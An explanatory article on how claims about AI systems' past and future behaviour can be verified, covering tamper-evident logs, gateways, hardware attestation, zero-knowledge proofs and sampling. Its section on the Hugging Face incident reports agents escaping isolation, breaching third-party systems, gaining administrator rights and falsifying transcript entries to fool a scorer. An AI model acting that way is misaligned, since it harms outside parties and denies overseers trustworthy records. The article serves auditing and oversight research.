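# What verification can and cannot establish about AI systems' past and future behaviour

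## What does it mean to verify a claim about an AI system?

Verifying a claim about an AI system means checking whether the claim is true, using evidence that the checker has reason to trust. Most such claims come from the companies and states that build or run the systems. They may concern how much computing power went into training a model, which safeguards were active on a given day, or whether an automated agent kept to its permissions. Customers, insurers, regulators and rival states have an interest in whether these claims are true, but most of them cannot inspect the systems directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that trusted ways to check claims about the most advanced models could also lower the risk of an arms race between states.

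Suppose a company delegates its purchasing to an AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself through other software. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, compares each one with its purchase order, and issues payment orders. The company's rule is that the agent may not pay any invoice above $10,000 without a manager's approval. Every payment order passes through a gateway, an ordinary program separate from the agent, which refuses any single order above $10,000 that lacks this approval. The agent logs its actions, and the bank keeps its own records.

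### Verification and its neighbours

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. A company that runs its agent on 500 sample invoices to see how many it matches correctly is evaluating the agent. If the company then advertises a 97 percent success rate, an outsider who checks whether the test produced that figure is verifying a claim. The outsider can confirm the figure even if the test was poor.

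The word "validation" has two uses. Engineers commonly say that verification asks whether a product meets its requirement, while validation asks whether the requirement was the right one. An auditor could verify that the agent never broke the $10,000 rule and still think the rule a bad one, since a fraudster can send ten false invoices for $9,000 each. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2019), the international standard for organisations that check claims professionally, defines the terms differently. Under this standard, verification confirms that a claim is truthfully stated, and validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The full text, reproduced in the Bahamas Bureau of Standards and Quality's *Conformity assessment* (2022), ties verification to events that have already occurred or results already obtained. A body that validates a projection in this sense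 has found its assumptions and methods reasonable, but the projection can still turn out wrong.

A forecast assigns a probability to a future event, and nobody can score it until the outcome is known. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats predicting future developments as part of monitoring the AI field as a whole, not as part of verification. Yet its description of verification includes claims about a system's "safety", as do many other descriptions. A claim that a system is safe nearly always combines statements about what has happened with predictions about what will happen. Only the statements about the past can be verified in the ISO sense, so someone must separate them from the predictions before checking them.

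### Prover, verifier, evidence, assumption

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from arms control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, defines the prover as the party trying to show that it follows an agreement, and the verifier as the party that examines the available information and draws conclusions. Here the company is the prover, and an outside auditor can be the verifier. Their interests conflict over what to disclose as well as over the result. The prover wants to protect its trade secrets. The verifier may have secrets too, as Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) points out, because a prover that knows the test questions in advance can prepare a system to pass them while defeating their purpose.

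Some claims cannot be verified. Harack and colleagues call an agreement verifiable in theory only if keeping or breaking it would leave evidence that the verifier could in principle obtain, which rules out claims purely about intent. By this standard, "No payment above $10,000 left this account in March" is verifiable in theory, but "The agent was trying to stay within its limit" is not.

That second claim is negative, and negative claims need more evidence. One bank entry shows that a payment took place, but to show that no other payment did, the company has to account for all its money. This is easier when the resource is finite. If the opening balance, minus the declared payments and plus the receipts, equals the closing balance, there was no hidden payment from that account. Harack and colleagues apply the same reasoning to computer chips, arguing that the more of a known stock the prover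 can account for, the less it can be using in secret. The weakness is that the full stock may not be known, since the company might hold a second account, just as a state might hold undeclared chips.

Evidence supports a claim only together with assumptions. An auditor relying on bank records, for example, assumes that the records are complete and that there are no accounts the auditor hasn't heard of. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends against using "verified" as a label on its own. A finding should state who did the checking, what evidence they used, how independent they were of the party that acted, and what rule they used to decide when to stop. Where full independence is impossible, it should also state the shared assumptions and the risk that remains after the check. Even then, the check provides only a degree of assurance. In 1988 US Secretary of State George Shultz,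 defending the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, testified that absolute, 100 percent verification did not exist, but that the treaty's layers of procedures were good enough.

### Three claims about the past

On 3 March the agent's log shows a payment of $9,200 to a supplier of office chairs. The company might be making any of three claims about it:

- **Recorded:** a genuine record of the payment exists.
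- **Executed:** the computation that the company names, say the approved version of the agent with its invoice-matching check, actually ran and produced the payment order.
- **Compliant:** the payment satisfied the spending rule.

Verifying one of these claims does not verify the next. Suppose the bank's statement matches the log to the cent, so the payment record is beyond dispute. A clerk may still have typed the payment in by hand. Or the company may have swapped in a cheaper model that skips the matching check, while the logging software kept writing "check passed" beside every invoice. In both cases, the payment record is genuine but the named computation never ran.

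Proof that the approved software ran does not establish that it followed the rules. Suppose the approved agent, running exactly as declared, receives an invoice for $18,000 and pays it in two orders of $9,000 without the required approval from a manager. Verifying which software ran would not rule out this violation. A payment can also comply with the limit even though the wrong program made it and nobody logged it, so compliance does not prove that the approved software ran or that the payment was recorded.

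Papers on AI agents draw similar distinctions. *Right to History* (2026) separates knowing what happened, proving it to third parties, and verifying that the actions stayed within authorised bounds. It finds that builders of agent systems have written many rules but neglected the evidence that anyone followed them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) adds that a record can exist but contain too little detail to be useful. Its example is a log that shows a database call but omits both the query and the data returned. The paper counts such an action as covered by the log but not recoverable from it.

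A claim about a whole period needs more evidence than a claim about one event. Verifying that "the agent complied throughout March" requires a record of every relevant payment, and the agent's own log is weak evidence that none is missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through a case in which an agent's log contains three emails while an independent gateway shows four. If the missing email broke the rule, the log looks the same as it would if the agent had complied. The paper also notes that agents often record their own approvals. For the purchasing agent, proof of a manager's consent should therefore come from the manager's system rather than the agent's own record.

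### Four claims about the future

The company's customers and insurers probably care more about next year than about March. Roughly from least to most ambitious, statements about next year can claim that a fixed mechanism will block a certain action, that failures will be rarer than a stated rate, that the system will behave well in general, or that no serious harm will result.

The blocking claim is the narrowest and has the best prospects of being verified, because it concerns one piece of software and one condition that the software tests. It also covers less than people tend to assume. The gateway checks payment orders, but the rule is about invoices, so the two $9,000 orders pass even though the gateway is working correctly.

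A rate claim, for example that fewer than one payment in 1,000 will go to the wrong payee, covers many cases but tolerates some failures. At 20,000 payments a year, it allows nearly 20 misdirected ones, and it does not limit how much money is lost in each. A claim that the system will behave well in general also covers situations that nobody has listed, such as a supplier in bankruptcy, a forged email from the chief executive, or an invoice with hidden instructions addressed to the agent. A claim that no serious harm will follow depends on people and events outside the system as well. For example, an agent that does everything right will still pay a thief who has taken over a supplier's bank account.

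| Claim about the purchasing agent | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded:** a genuine record exists of the $9,200 payment on 3 March | The log entry, the bank's own statement | Which software made the payment; whether the log omits other payments |
| **Executed:** the approved agent, with its matching check, processed that invoice | A signed statement from the machine that ran it; a repeat run on the same inputs | Whether the payment obeyed the rule; whether another program was also paying invoices |
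| **Compliant:** in March the agent paid no invoice above $10,000 without approval | Complete payment and invoice records, the managers' approvals, the text of the rule | Whether the rule was a sensible one; what the agent does in April |
| **Blocking:** the gateway will refuse any single order above $10,000 that lacks approval | The gateway's code and settings, tests of it, controls on who can change it | Split payments; payments by another route; later changes to the gateway |
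| **Rate:** fewer than one payment in 1,000 will go to the wrong payee | Error counts from a large sample of invoices and from past use | Whether next year's invoices resemble the sample; how costly the rare errors are |
| **General good behaviour:** the agent will handle the company's money properly in whatever situation arises | Varied tests, past conduct, study of the model's inner workings | Situations that nobody tried; changes to the model; conduct that differs under test |
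| **No serious harm:** use of the agent will cause no grave loss to anyone | All of the above, with loss histories and forecasts | What fraudsters, suppliers and banks will do; events that nobody foresaw |

The evidence in the last four rows is about the past or the present. An auditor can verify that the gateway contained certain code on Tuesday, or that the agent made two errors on 5,000 sample invoices. To apply either finding to next year, the auditor must also assume that the code will stay in place or that the invoices will keep coming from the same sort of supplier, and inspecting Tuesday's code cannot establish either assumption.

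Computer scientists also use "program verification" or "formal verification" to mean a mathematical proof that a program has some property every time it runs, including in future runs. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), for example, treats program verification as settling whether a given program always halts. Such a proof applies to the program as written, under stated assumptions. It is best to call it a proof, so that nobody mistakes it for a check of what a system did.

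### When the check happens

Harack and colleagues distinguish four steps in verification that may happen at different times in a complex scheme: the prover puts the rule into practice, the prover gives the verifier a commitment about what it did, the verifier becomes able to check the claim, and enforcement follows if the check has found a breach.

Suppose the purchasing agent pays its invoices on 3 March, subject to the limit. That night the company sends the auditor a commitment, which is a short cryptographic value computed from the day's log. The value does not reveal the log's contents, but it will no longer match the log if anyone alters an entry. In June the company hands over the log, and the auditor recomputes the value and compares the payments with the rule. If the auditor has found a breach, the insurer raises the premium in July.

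The commitment prevents the company from altering its records undetected between March and June. It does not show that the log was accurate on the night of 3 March, because a commitment fixes data whether or not they are true. In the scheme Harack describes, the hardware therefore generates commitments as the computation runs, in a way that the verifier has grounds to trust.

The parties may accept a delay between an AI system's use and the check on it because checking rules on every use of a large system while it runs may be infeasible at scale. They may also accept one for political reasons, when they want the sensitive data examined only in a special facility. Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to press for short delays, which limit how long a prover can break the rules unnoticed. They expect provers often to prefer long delays, which let secrets become outdated before anyone sees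 them. But a prover that wants the agreement to last may also want quick checks, because they make cheating less attractive to both sides.

Even a check made almost immediately after an action covers only past behaviour. A monitor that reads each payment within a second of its release is checking a payment that has already been made. The gateway does better because it acts before the money moves, but it inspects an order the agent has already written, and its approval covers only that order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions both during and after execution. In practice, verification during execution can cover only the steps recorded so far.

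Under the ISO standard, a verification statement describes the situation only at the moment of issue. ISO's companion guidance, *Conformity assessment* (2024), explains that such statements normally have no period of validity, and that each later verification is a new exercise that does not extend the earlier one. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings about AI companies carry explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions fail, because a conclusion that was accurate when the auditors reached it may mislead within days or weeks. If an auditor reports in June on a company's purchasing agent as it was in March, the company may have changed the model behind it twice in the meantime.

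## Can a record of what an AI system did be shown to be genuine and complete?

An auditor can show that nobody has altered a record since a particular moment, using well-understood mathematics that requires little computation. Showing that the record is complete is much harder, because an event that nobody logged leaves no entry to check.

### How a tamper-evident log works

On the night of 3 March, the company with the purchasing agent sends its auditor a commitment produced by a hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256). The same data always produce the same hash. Changing one digit of a payment produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

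The simplest way to protect a log is to chain its entries. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the hash of the last entry depends on all the others. If the company alters the third payment of the day, the hash stored in the fourth entry no longer matches. The company can recompute every later link, but the final hash will then differ from the one it gave the auditor. The drawback is that checking one payment against the final hash requires every later entry.

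A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. Suppose the agent made eight payments on 3 March. The logging software hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8, and then hashes the results in pairs: h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. Hashing h12 with h34 gives h1234, and hashing h56 with h78 gives h5678. Hashing those two together gives a single hash, the root, which the auditor receives.

Suppose the $9,200 payment for office chairs is entry 3. To prove that it was in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the root from 3 March, the entry was in the log that night in exactly this form. The auditor does not need to see the other seven payments.

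Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to this "inclusion proof". Since 2²⁰ is about a million, proving that one payment is in a log of a million takes about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar "consistency proof" shows that yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's.

The log's operator then signs the root, together with the number of entries and the time, so that it cannot later disown that version. The last step is to give the signed root to someone outside the operator's control, partly because the timestamp is only as reliable as the signer's clock and honesty. A company that keeps both the log and the signing key can change the record of a payment, rebuild the tree and sign the new root. It can also show one log to its auditor and another to its insurer. *Right to History* points out that the auditor and insurer would discover this only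 if they compared roots, or if the operator published the root where both could see it. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already uses such trees for billions of certificates.

### What a published root leaves open

The protection starts when the root leaves the company. If the company sends the root at midnight, it can edit the afternoon's entries until then. Publishing the root more often shortens this window, but the root, like any commitment, does not show that the entries were true when the agent wrote them.

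The tree also does not reveal omissions. If the agent made a ninth payment and nobody logged it, the tree over the other eight is still valid and every proof from it succeeds. Numbering the entries exposes a removed entry, because the removal leaves a gap in the numbers, but it does not expose an event that was never logged. A company can therefore meet a legal duty to keep logs even if those logs are incomplete.

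### Sending every action through one gateway

Evidence that a record is complete has to come from how the system is built. If an agent can act only through one program, and that program logs each action before carrying it out, every action will be in the log. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) works out what this requires. In its design, the language model proposes an action, a gateway allows or refuses it, an "effector" carries it out, and a recorder signs an entry for each step.

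For the purchasing agent, their conditions are that only the effector holds credentials that can move money, that it waits for the recorder's signed acknowledgement before each payment, and that only the recorder has its signing key. Every payment then has a log entry made before it. An entry does not prove that the payment was made, though. If the effector crashes just after the acknowledgement, the log contains a payment that never went out, and the auditor needs the bank statement to discover this.

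Cryptography cannot guarantee these conditions. Rhodes and Kang make this explicit in their main result, which limits the chance that an attacker produces a record that passes every check although the system broke one of its guarantees:

P(accepted but false) ≤ δ + ε(missing entries) + ε(undeclared inputs) + ε(clock errors)

Here δ is the chance of forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash, which is negligible with sound cryptography. The three ε terms are failure rates of the deployment, and Rhodes and Kang do not give values for them. A leaked bank password raises the first, and the leak does not show up in the log. The result also covers only actions inside a boundary the company has declared. If the company leaves a second bank account outside that boundary, payments from it can go unlogged without violating any of the conditions.

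Rhodes and Kang tested their own prototype on a single machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which lengthened a minimal task by 65.9 percent but a batch of fifty parallel tasks by only 4.4 percent. A typical record of eight events was about 1.1 kilobytes after compression. This excludes the documents and tool responses needed to replay the run, which could add ten to a hundred times as much for an agent that reads long texts.

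Rhodes and Kang also fed the checking software records with altered, reordered or deleted entries, and records of actions that had bypassed the gateway. It rejected all of them, over 10,000 trials for each class of attack. They caution that this confirms the mechanism works, not that the system is secure. The test also provides little evidence of completeness, because the actions that bypassed the gateway still appeared in the record, but without the gateway's permission. The software checks only the record, so it could not have detected an action missing from it.

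*Right to History* describes a prototype called PunkGo, which keeps a Merkle-tree log on the user's own computer. In its author's tests, a typical action took less than 1.3 milliseconds to process, and the program handled about 400 actions per second. When the author logged five actions and then changed the third directly in the database, the proof for that entry no longer matched the original root. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes long and took about 19 milliseconds to produce. Testing with 100,000 entries was impractical because the prototype loads every stored hash for each proof, which the author regards as a fixable engineering problem.

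PunkGo provides weaker evidence that a record is complete than the gateway design does, because the agent runs commands itself and reports them afterwards. PunkGo checks a report's format, but not whether the files mentioned in the report exist. If the agent runs a command without reporting it, the log has no entry for that command. PunkGo also leaves out actions that it refuses. In a test with twenty submitted actions, the five that exceeded the agent's permissions did not appear in the log. The author defends this omission as a deliberate trade-off, but an investigator would probably want to see those five attempts first.

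PunkGo has no defence against a user with full administrator rights, who can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that user is usually the owner. The log can therefore give the owner good evidence about the agent, but it gives an outsider little protection against tampering by the owner unless someone else regularly receives the tree's roots.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

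Investigators of a real incident must work with whatever records exist. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

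OpenAI then let in two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on two records. One is a copy of an improvised message board where agents exchanged messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The other is a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also had no access to the internal research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

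METR could test whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with the message board. Each message on the board should correspond to an action in some agent's transcript, so a message without one suggests a missing or incomplete transcript. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

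For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that matched a simple search for use of the board. METR sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. For six more, it identified the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended early or was missing a section after the agent's computing environment reset. It could not match the remaining message to any agent. METR concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it. With one unmatched message in 100, the true gap could be as large as about 5 percent, so "well over 95 percent" is slightly generous if it rests on the sample alone. The test also cannot detect an agent that is missing from both the board and the transcripts. METR knew that agents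 had exchanged some information through other channels, but judged the share to be small.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign that it had. But the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, about 7 percent, so that the transcript showed a result the displayed command had not produced. Judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, and it could not rule out subtler ones. A Merkle tree over these transcripts would not have detected the falsifications, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them.

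METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the message board but never saw one succeed, so it considers it unlikely that agents changed the record in any way that matters. It cannot exclude this, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not make the copy until 20 July. If OpenAI had sent the root of a hash tree of the board's contents to an outside party on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone later changed the messages posted before then.

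The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, interpolating for the steps in between, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. It found the estimates quite accurate in most cases. They were good enough for an hour-by-hour account, but not for determining which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

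### What the investigators established, inferred and left open

METR's firmest findings are counts and dates. Roughly 1,200 agents took part on the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 11 July, and most of the agents stopped running early the next day. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the remaining access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. This corroboration is valuable because Hugging Face has its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI.

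The evidence that about 700 agents joined the attack is less direct, because METR used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts and label what each agent was doing. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so nobody could have read them all in six days. METR reports that its AI assistants made errors that it overlooked for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that its staff would have noticed.

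The agents' motives are even less certain. METR writes that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It bases this on an AI analysis of the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in task solutions or earlier attempts in 89. When the AI had to pick one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or attempts for about 30 percent. METR had no time to check these labels in detail. Even if the labels were perfect, the text would show only what the agents wrote before acting, which is useful evidence about motive but cannot verify a claim about intent.

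METR could not explain why so many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, though it suspected that some outside process had ended their runs. It also could not rule out that a few agents running on other models had taken part. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents had attacked other targets for other reasons. METR has argued that a full independent investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that this could take weeks or months.

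### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. OpenAI's report is shorter, at 37 pages to METR's 91 according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but it covers a longer period. It dates the behaviour that led to the breach to more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and treats the breach as a failure of alignment (getting the models to pursue the intended goals) as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and its agents also entered other third parties' systems.

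METR's work does not confirm these additional findings. Its investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was not part of their task. The two accounts are also not fully independent, since OpenAI supplied most of METR's data and drew on METR's findings for its own report. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's text. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in its report. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings.

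OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible even without outside confirmation, because a company has little reason to invent warnings that it missed. Its more favourable claims need more support. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims in a section heading that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The models in the tests ran under reduced safeguards, so even a perfect log of July's events could not show whether this is true. An outsider could test the claim by running those guardrails on the transcripts, but METR had agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

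## Can it be shown which computations were run, and that no others were?

A company can show that a particular computation ran, and the most rigorous way of doing so takes far fewer resources than it did in 2024. The best evidence that nothing else ran is an account of how much computing power the company had and what used it. This limits how large a hidden computation could have been, but it cannot rule out a small one.

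A log does not prove even that the computations it lists were run. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger for training runs in which a hash chain links the training documents to the finished model. An auditor can confirm that every link matches, but the paper acknowledges that this does not show that the training was done correctly. The purchasing agent's log has the same weakness.

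### Running the computation again

The most direct check is to repeat some of the work. For each invoice, the company saves the input, the output, the program, its random settings and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. It sends the auditor a commitment to all of this at the time. Later the auditor picks some invoices at random, reruns the model on them using a trusted machine, and compares the outputs. Repeating 1 percent of the runs adds about 1 percent to the computing bill.

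An honest re-run may still give a slightly different result, because chips that work in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The auditor has to allow for these differences, and a dishonest company can try to hide a change within that allowance. *DiFR* (2025) is one of several methods for checking outputs despite such variation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists recognising code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an open problem.

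Repeating a computation also requires the model's weights, which are usually a trade secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes repeating it in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, which the report calls "a tall order".

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a run without repeating all of it. The company commits to all the intermediate values that the model computes, then reveals those along a path through the network for checking. With Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds. The method relies on what the paper calls separability, roughly the assumption that a different computation would leave recognisably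 different intermediate values. This is a weaker foundation than the difficult mathematical problems that cryptography relies on.

### Signed statements from secure hardware

An attestation from the machine lets an auditor check which software it loaded without rerunning the computation. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into the chip. When the machine starts, its hardware hashes the software it loads. The chip then signs these hashes together with a fresh number from the auditor, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the approved program and model. A match shows that the machine loaded the approved software when it started.

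Harack and colleagues report that some leading AI chips already have the necessary features, known as "confidential computing". These features also keep data hidden while the chip processes it, so two parties can agree on a program and run it without seeing each other's secrets. The main expense is replacing older chips that are not secure enough, which Baker and colleagues expect operators may have to do.

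All of this assumes that the key stays secret and that the chip is what its maker claims. Researchers have published physical attacks on secure hardware, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, treats it as generally understood that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation. He suggests also inspecting chips physically, because most such attacks leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide. Inspection does not help against a dishonest manufacturer because, as Harack and colleagues point out, nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

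### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor confirm that an output came from a particular model without seeing the model's weights or trusting the machine. The company first commits to the weights. It then runs the model, expresses each step of the calculation as an equation, and computes a short proof that all the equations hold. The proof system combines the equations using random numbers that the company cannot choose, so a single false equation would almost certainly make the check fail. For Llama-2-7B, a 2024 system called zkLLM produced a 183-kilobyte proof in 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds.

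zkLLM would need about 13 minutes to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters, although *DiFR* repeats an estimate of about 18 days. That estimate multiplies the 803 seconds for proving one pass through the model by 2,000, as if every token needed its own proof. But *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time for this model at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, which agrees with 803 seconds only if the pass already covered about 2,000 tokens. One pass can cover the whole reply because the reply is complete before the proving starts.

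Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on a model with 32 billion parameters, or roughly 30 to 50 seconds for 2,000 tokens. Part of the gain comes from a faster chip. *Sable* is not yet zero-knowledge, so its proofs do not guarantee that the weights stay secret. Another system, FlashProve, is zero-knowledge, and its reported time per parameter per token is similar, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token.

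*Sable*'s proof is practical for an occasional disputed payment, but proving everything a data centre does would still take a great deal of computing. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second needs about 0.16 milliseconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model. By this rough estimate, *Sable*'s proof takes about a hundred times as long as the computation itself.

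Proving training is harder still. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers further training that adjusts only small additions to a model, and reports about 17 or 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on the size of the additions. Ten thousand steps would take one prover two to four days, and four graphics chips could then combine the proofs into a single certificate in about nine minutes. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models of just over a billion parameters. At that speed, a trillion tokens would take one machine about 3,000 years, so such proofs can be used to spot-check a large training run but not to cover all of it. *OVIG* (2026) also finds that proof systems need too much computation for routine training of large models.

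These proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, which are more reliable than a manufacturer's word. But a proof shows only that an output came from the model the company committed to. Someone must still establish that this was the approved model.

### Training transcripts and saved weights

Shavit proposed a way to check large training runs without proving every step. At random moments during training, each chip's built-in software pauses the work, copies the part of the model's weights held on that chip to storage, and keeps a hash of them where the owner cannot change it. The company saves a transcript of the run, consisting of the data in order, the settings, the random seed and intermediate versions of the weights.

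An inspector later reads the hash from a chip and asks the company for the matching weights and the transcript that supposedly produced them. The two sides re-run parts of the transcript to check that training leads from one saved version of the weights to the next. If it does, the inspector knows approximately which data and methods the company used, and can compare them with the rules. Secure procedures could allow this without showing the inspector the data.

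The scheme relies on the difficulty of inventing a false transcript that ends in the same weights. Even if each number is rounded to a single bit, one chip's share of the weights has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, so nobody will hit the right one by chance. A forger might still construct a convincing transcript deliberately, and Shavit calls it only "plausible" that this would be very difficult. Training also does not repeat exactly, so the inspector needs a tolerance here too. *OVIG* notes that many replay checks reduce a whole stretch of training to one number, the distance between the reported and replayed weights at the end of that stretch.

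In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a working system along similar lines. At every weight update, it records hashes of the data batch and of the optimiser's state (the running figures that guide the next update), and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also replays a random 1 percent of the updates. On models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it almost always detected training data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier studies found sufficient to corrupt a model. In the main test, with two billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

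This overhead is low enough for ordinary use, but keeping it that low requires a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computers and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate or modify this program. A trainer who did either could sign false records, and a company or state with a lot at stake would have time to try.

The system can also support a limited negative claim. Each update starts from the weights at which the previous one ended, so no unrecorded update can have occurred between the first weights and the last. If the verifier can inspect the training data, the records can therefore show that a given document was not used in the run, though they cannot rule out that the trainer built a second model on other machines.

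### Why "nothing else ran" is harder

A state needs far more evidence to show that it lacks an AI capability than to show that it has one. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. They write that verifiable computing can prove that a computation took place, but not that no other operations did. Verifiable confidential computing, which they describe as an ideal, would keep all of the owner's work secret while letting the owner later prove exactly and completely what it was.

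They know of no system that achieves this, but they propose an approximation with two data centres. In the first, the owner runs its workloads while the chips or network equipment send out commitments to all the data that pass through. In the second, on neutral ground, the owner reveals the data to a sealed program, which checks that they match the commitments and comply with the rules. Both sides learn only the result. Inspectors must also verify all the hardware and every outside connection, because the scheme would fail if even one cable were unmonitored. An AI system that uses the internet while it works may pose problems that the scheme cannot solve, because data can enter and leave through outside services.

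Harack and colleagues describe three ways to cover everything outside such a sealed site. The first is to require declarations of sites, equipment and activities, so that inspectors have specific claims to check. The second is to search separately for what the declarations omit, for example with satellites or intelligence. The third is to account for computing power, a finite input, in the same way as the company's bank balance. Inspectors can test the declarations by sampling, and accounting limits what the declarations may have left out.

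### What a sample can find

Suppose an auditor divides a data centre's recorded work into segments, and a share f of them contains a violation. One segment picked at random is clean with probability 1 − f. If the auditor picks k segments, all of them are clean with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding a violation is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of segments contain violations, checking 300 randomly chosen segments gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one segment in a million does, the chance falls to 0.03 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take about three million samples. Sampling therefore works well for finding a forbidden training run that occupies many chips for weeks, but it is nearly useless for finding a single forbidden request to a model, however harmful the answer.

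The formula also assumes that the company cannot predict which segments will be selected, that the auditor will recognise a violation when they see it, and that every segment is in the pool. Work that the company never recorded cannot be selected.

Shavit uses the same reasoning to calculate how many chips inspectors would need to examine. Solving the formula for k, and writing p for the desired chance of detection, gives

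k = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the hidden run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved at least one copy of its weights during the monitoring period. If a chip saves a copy every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, that chance is 95 percent. In his example, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would occupy 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, that is 0.3 percent of them, and a 90 percent chance of detection requires 771 inspections a year.

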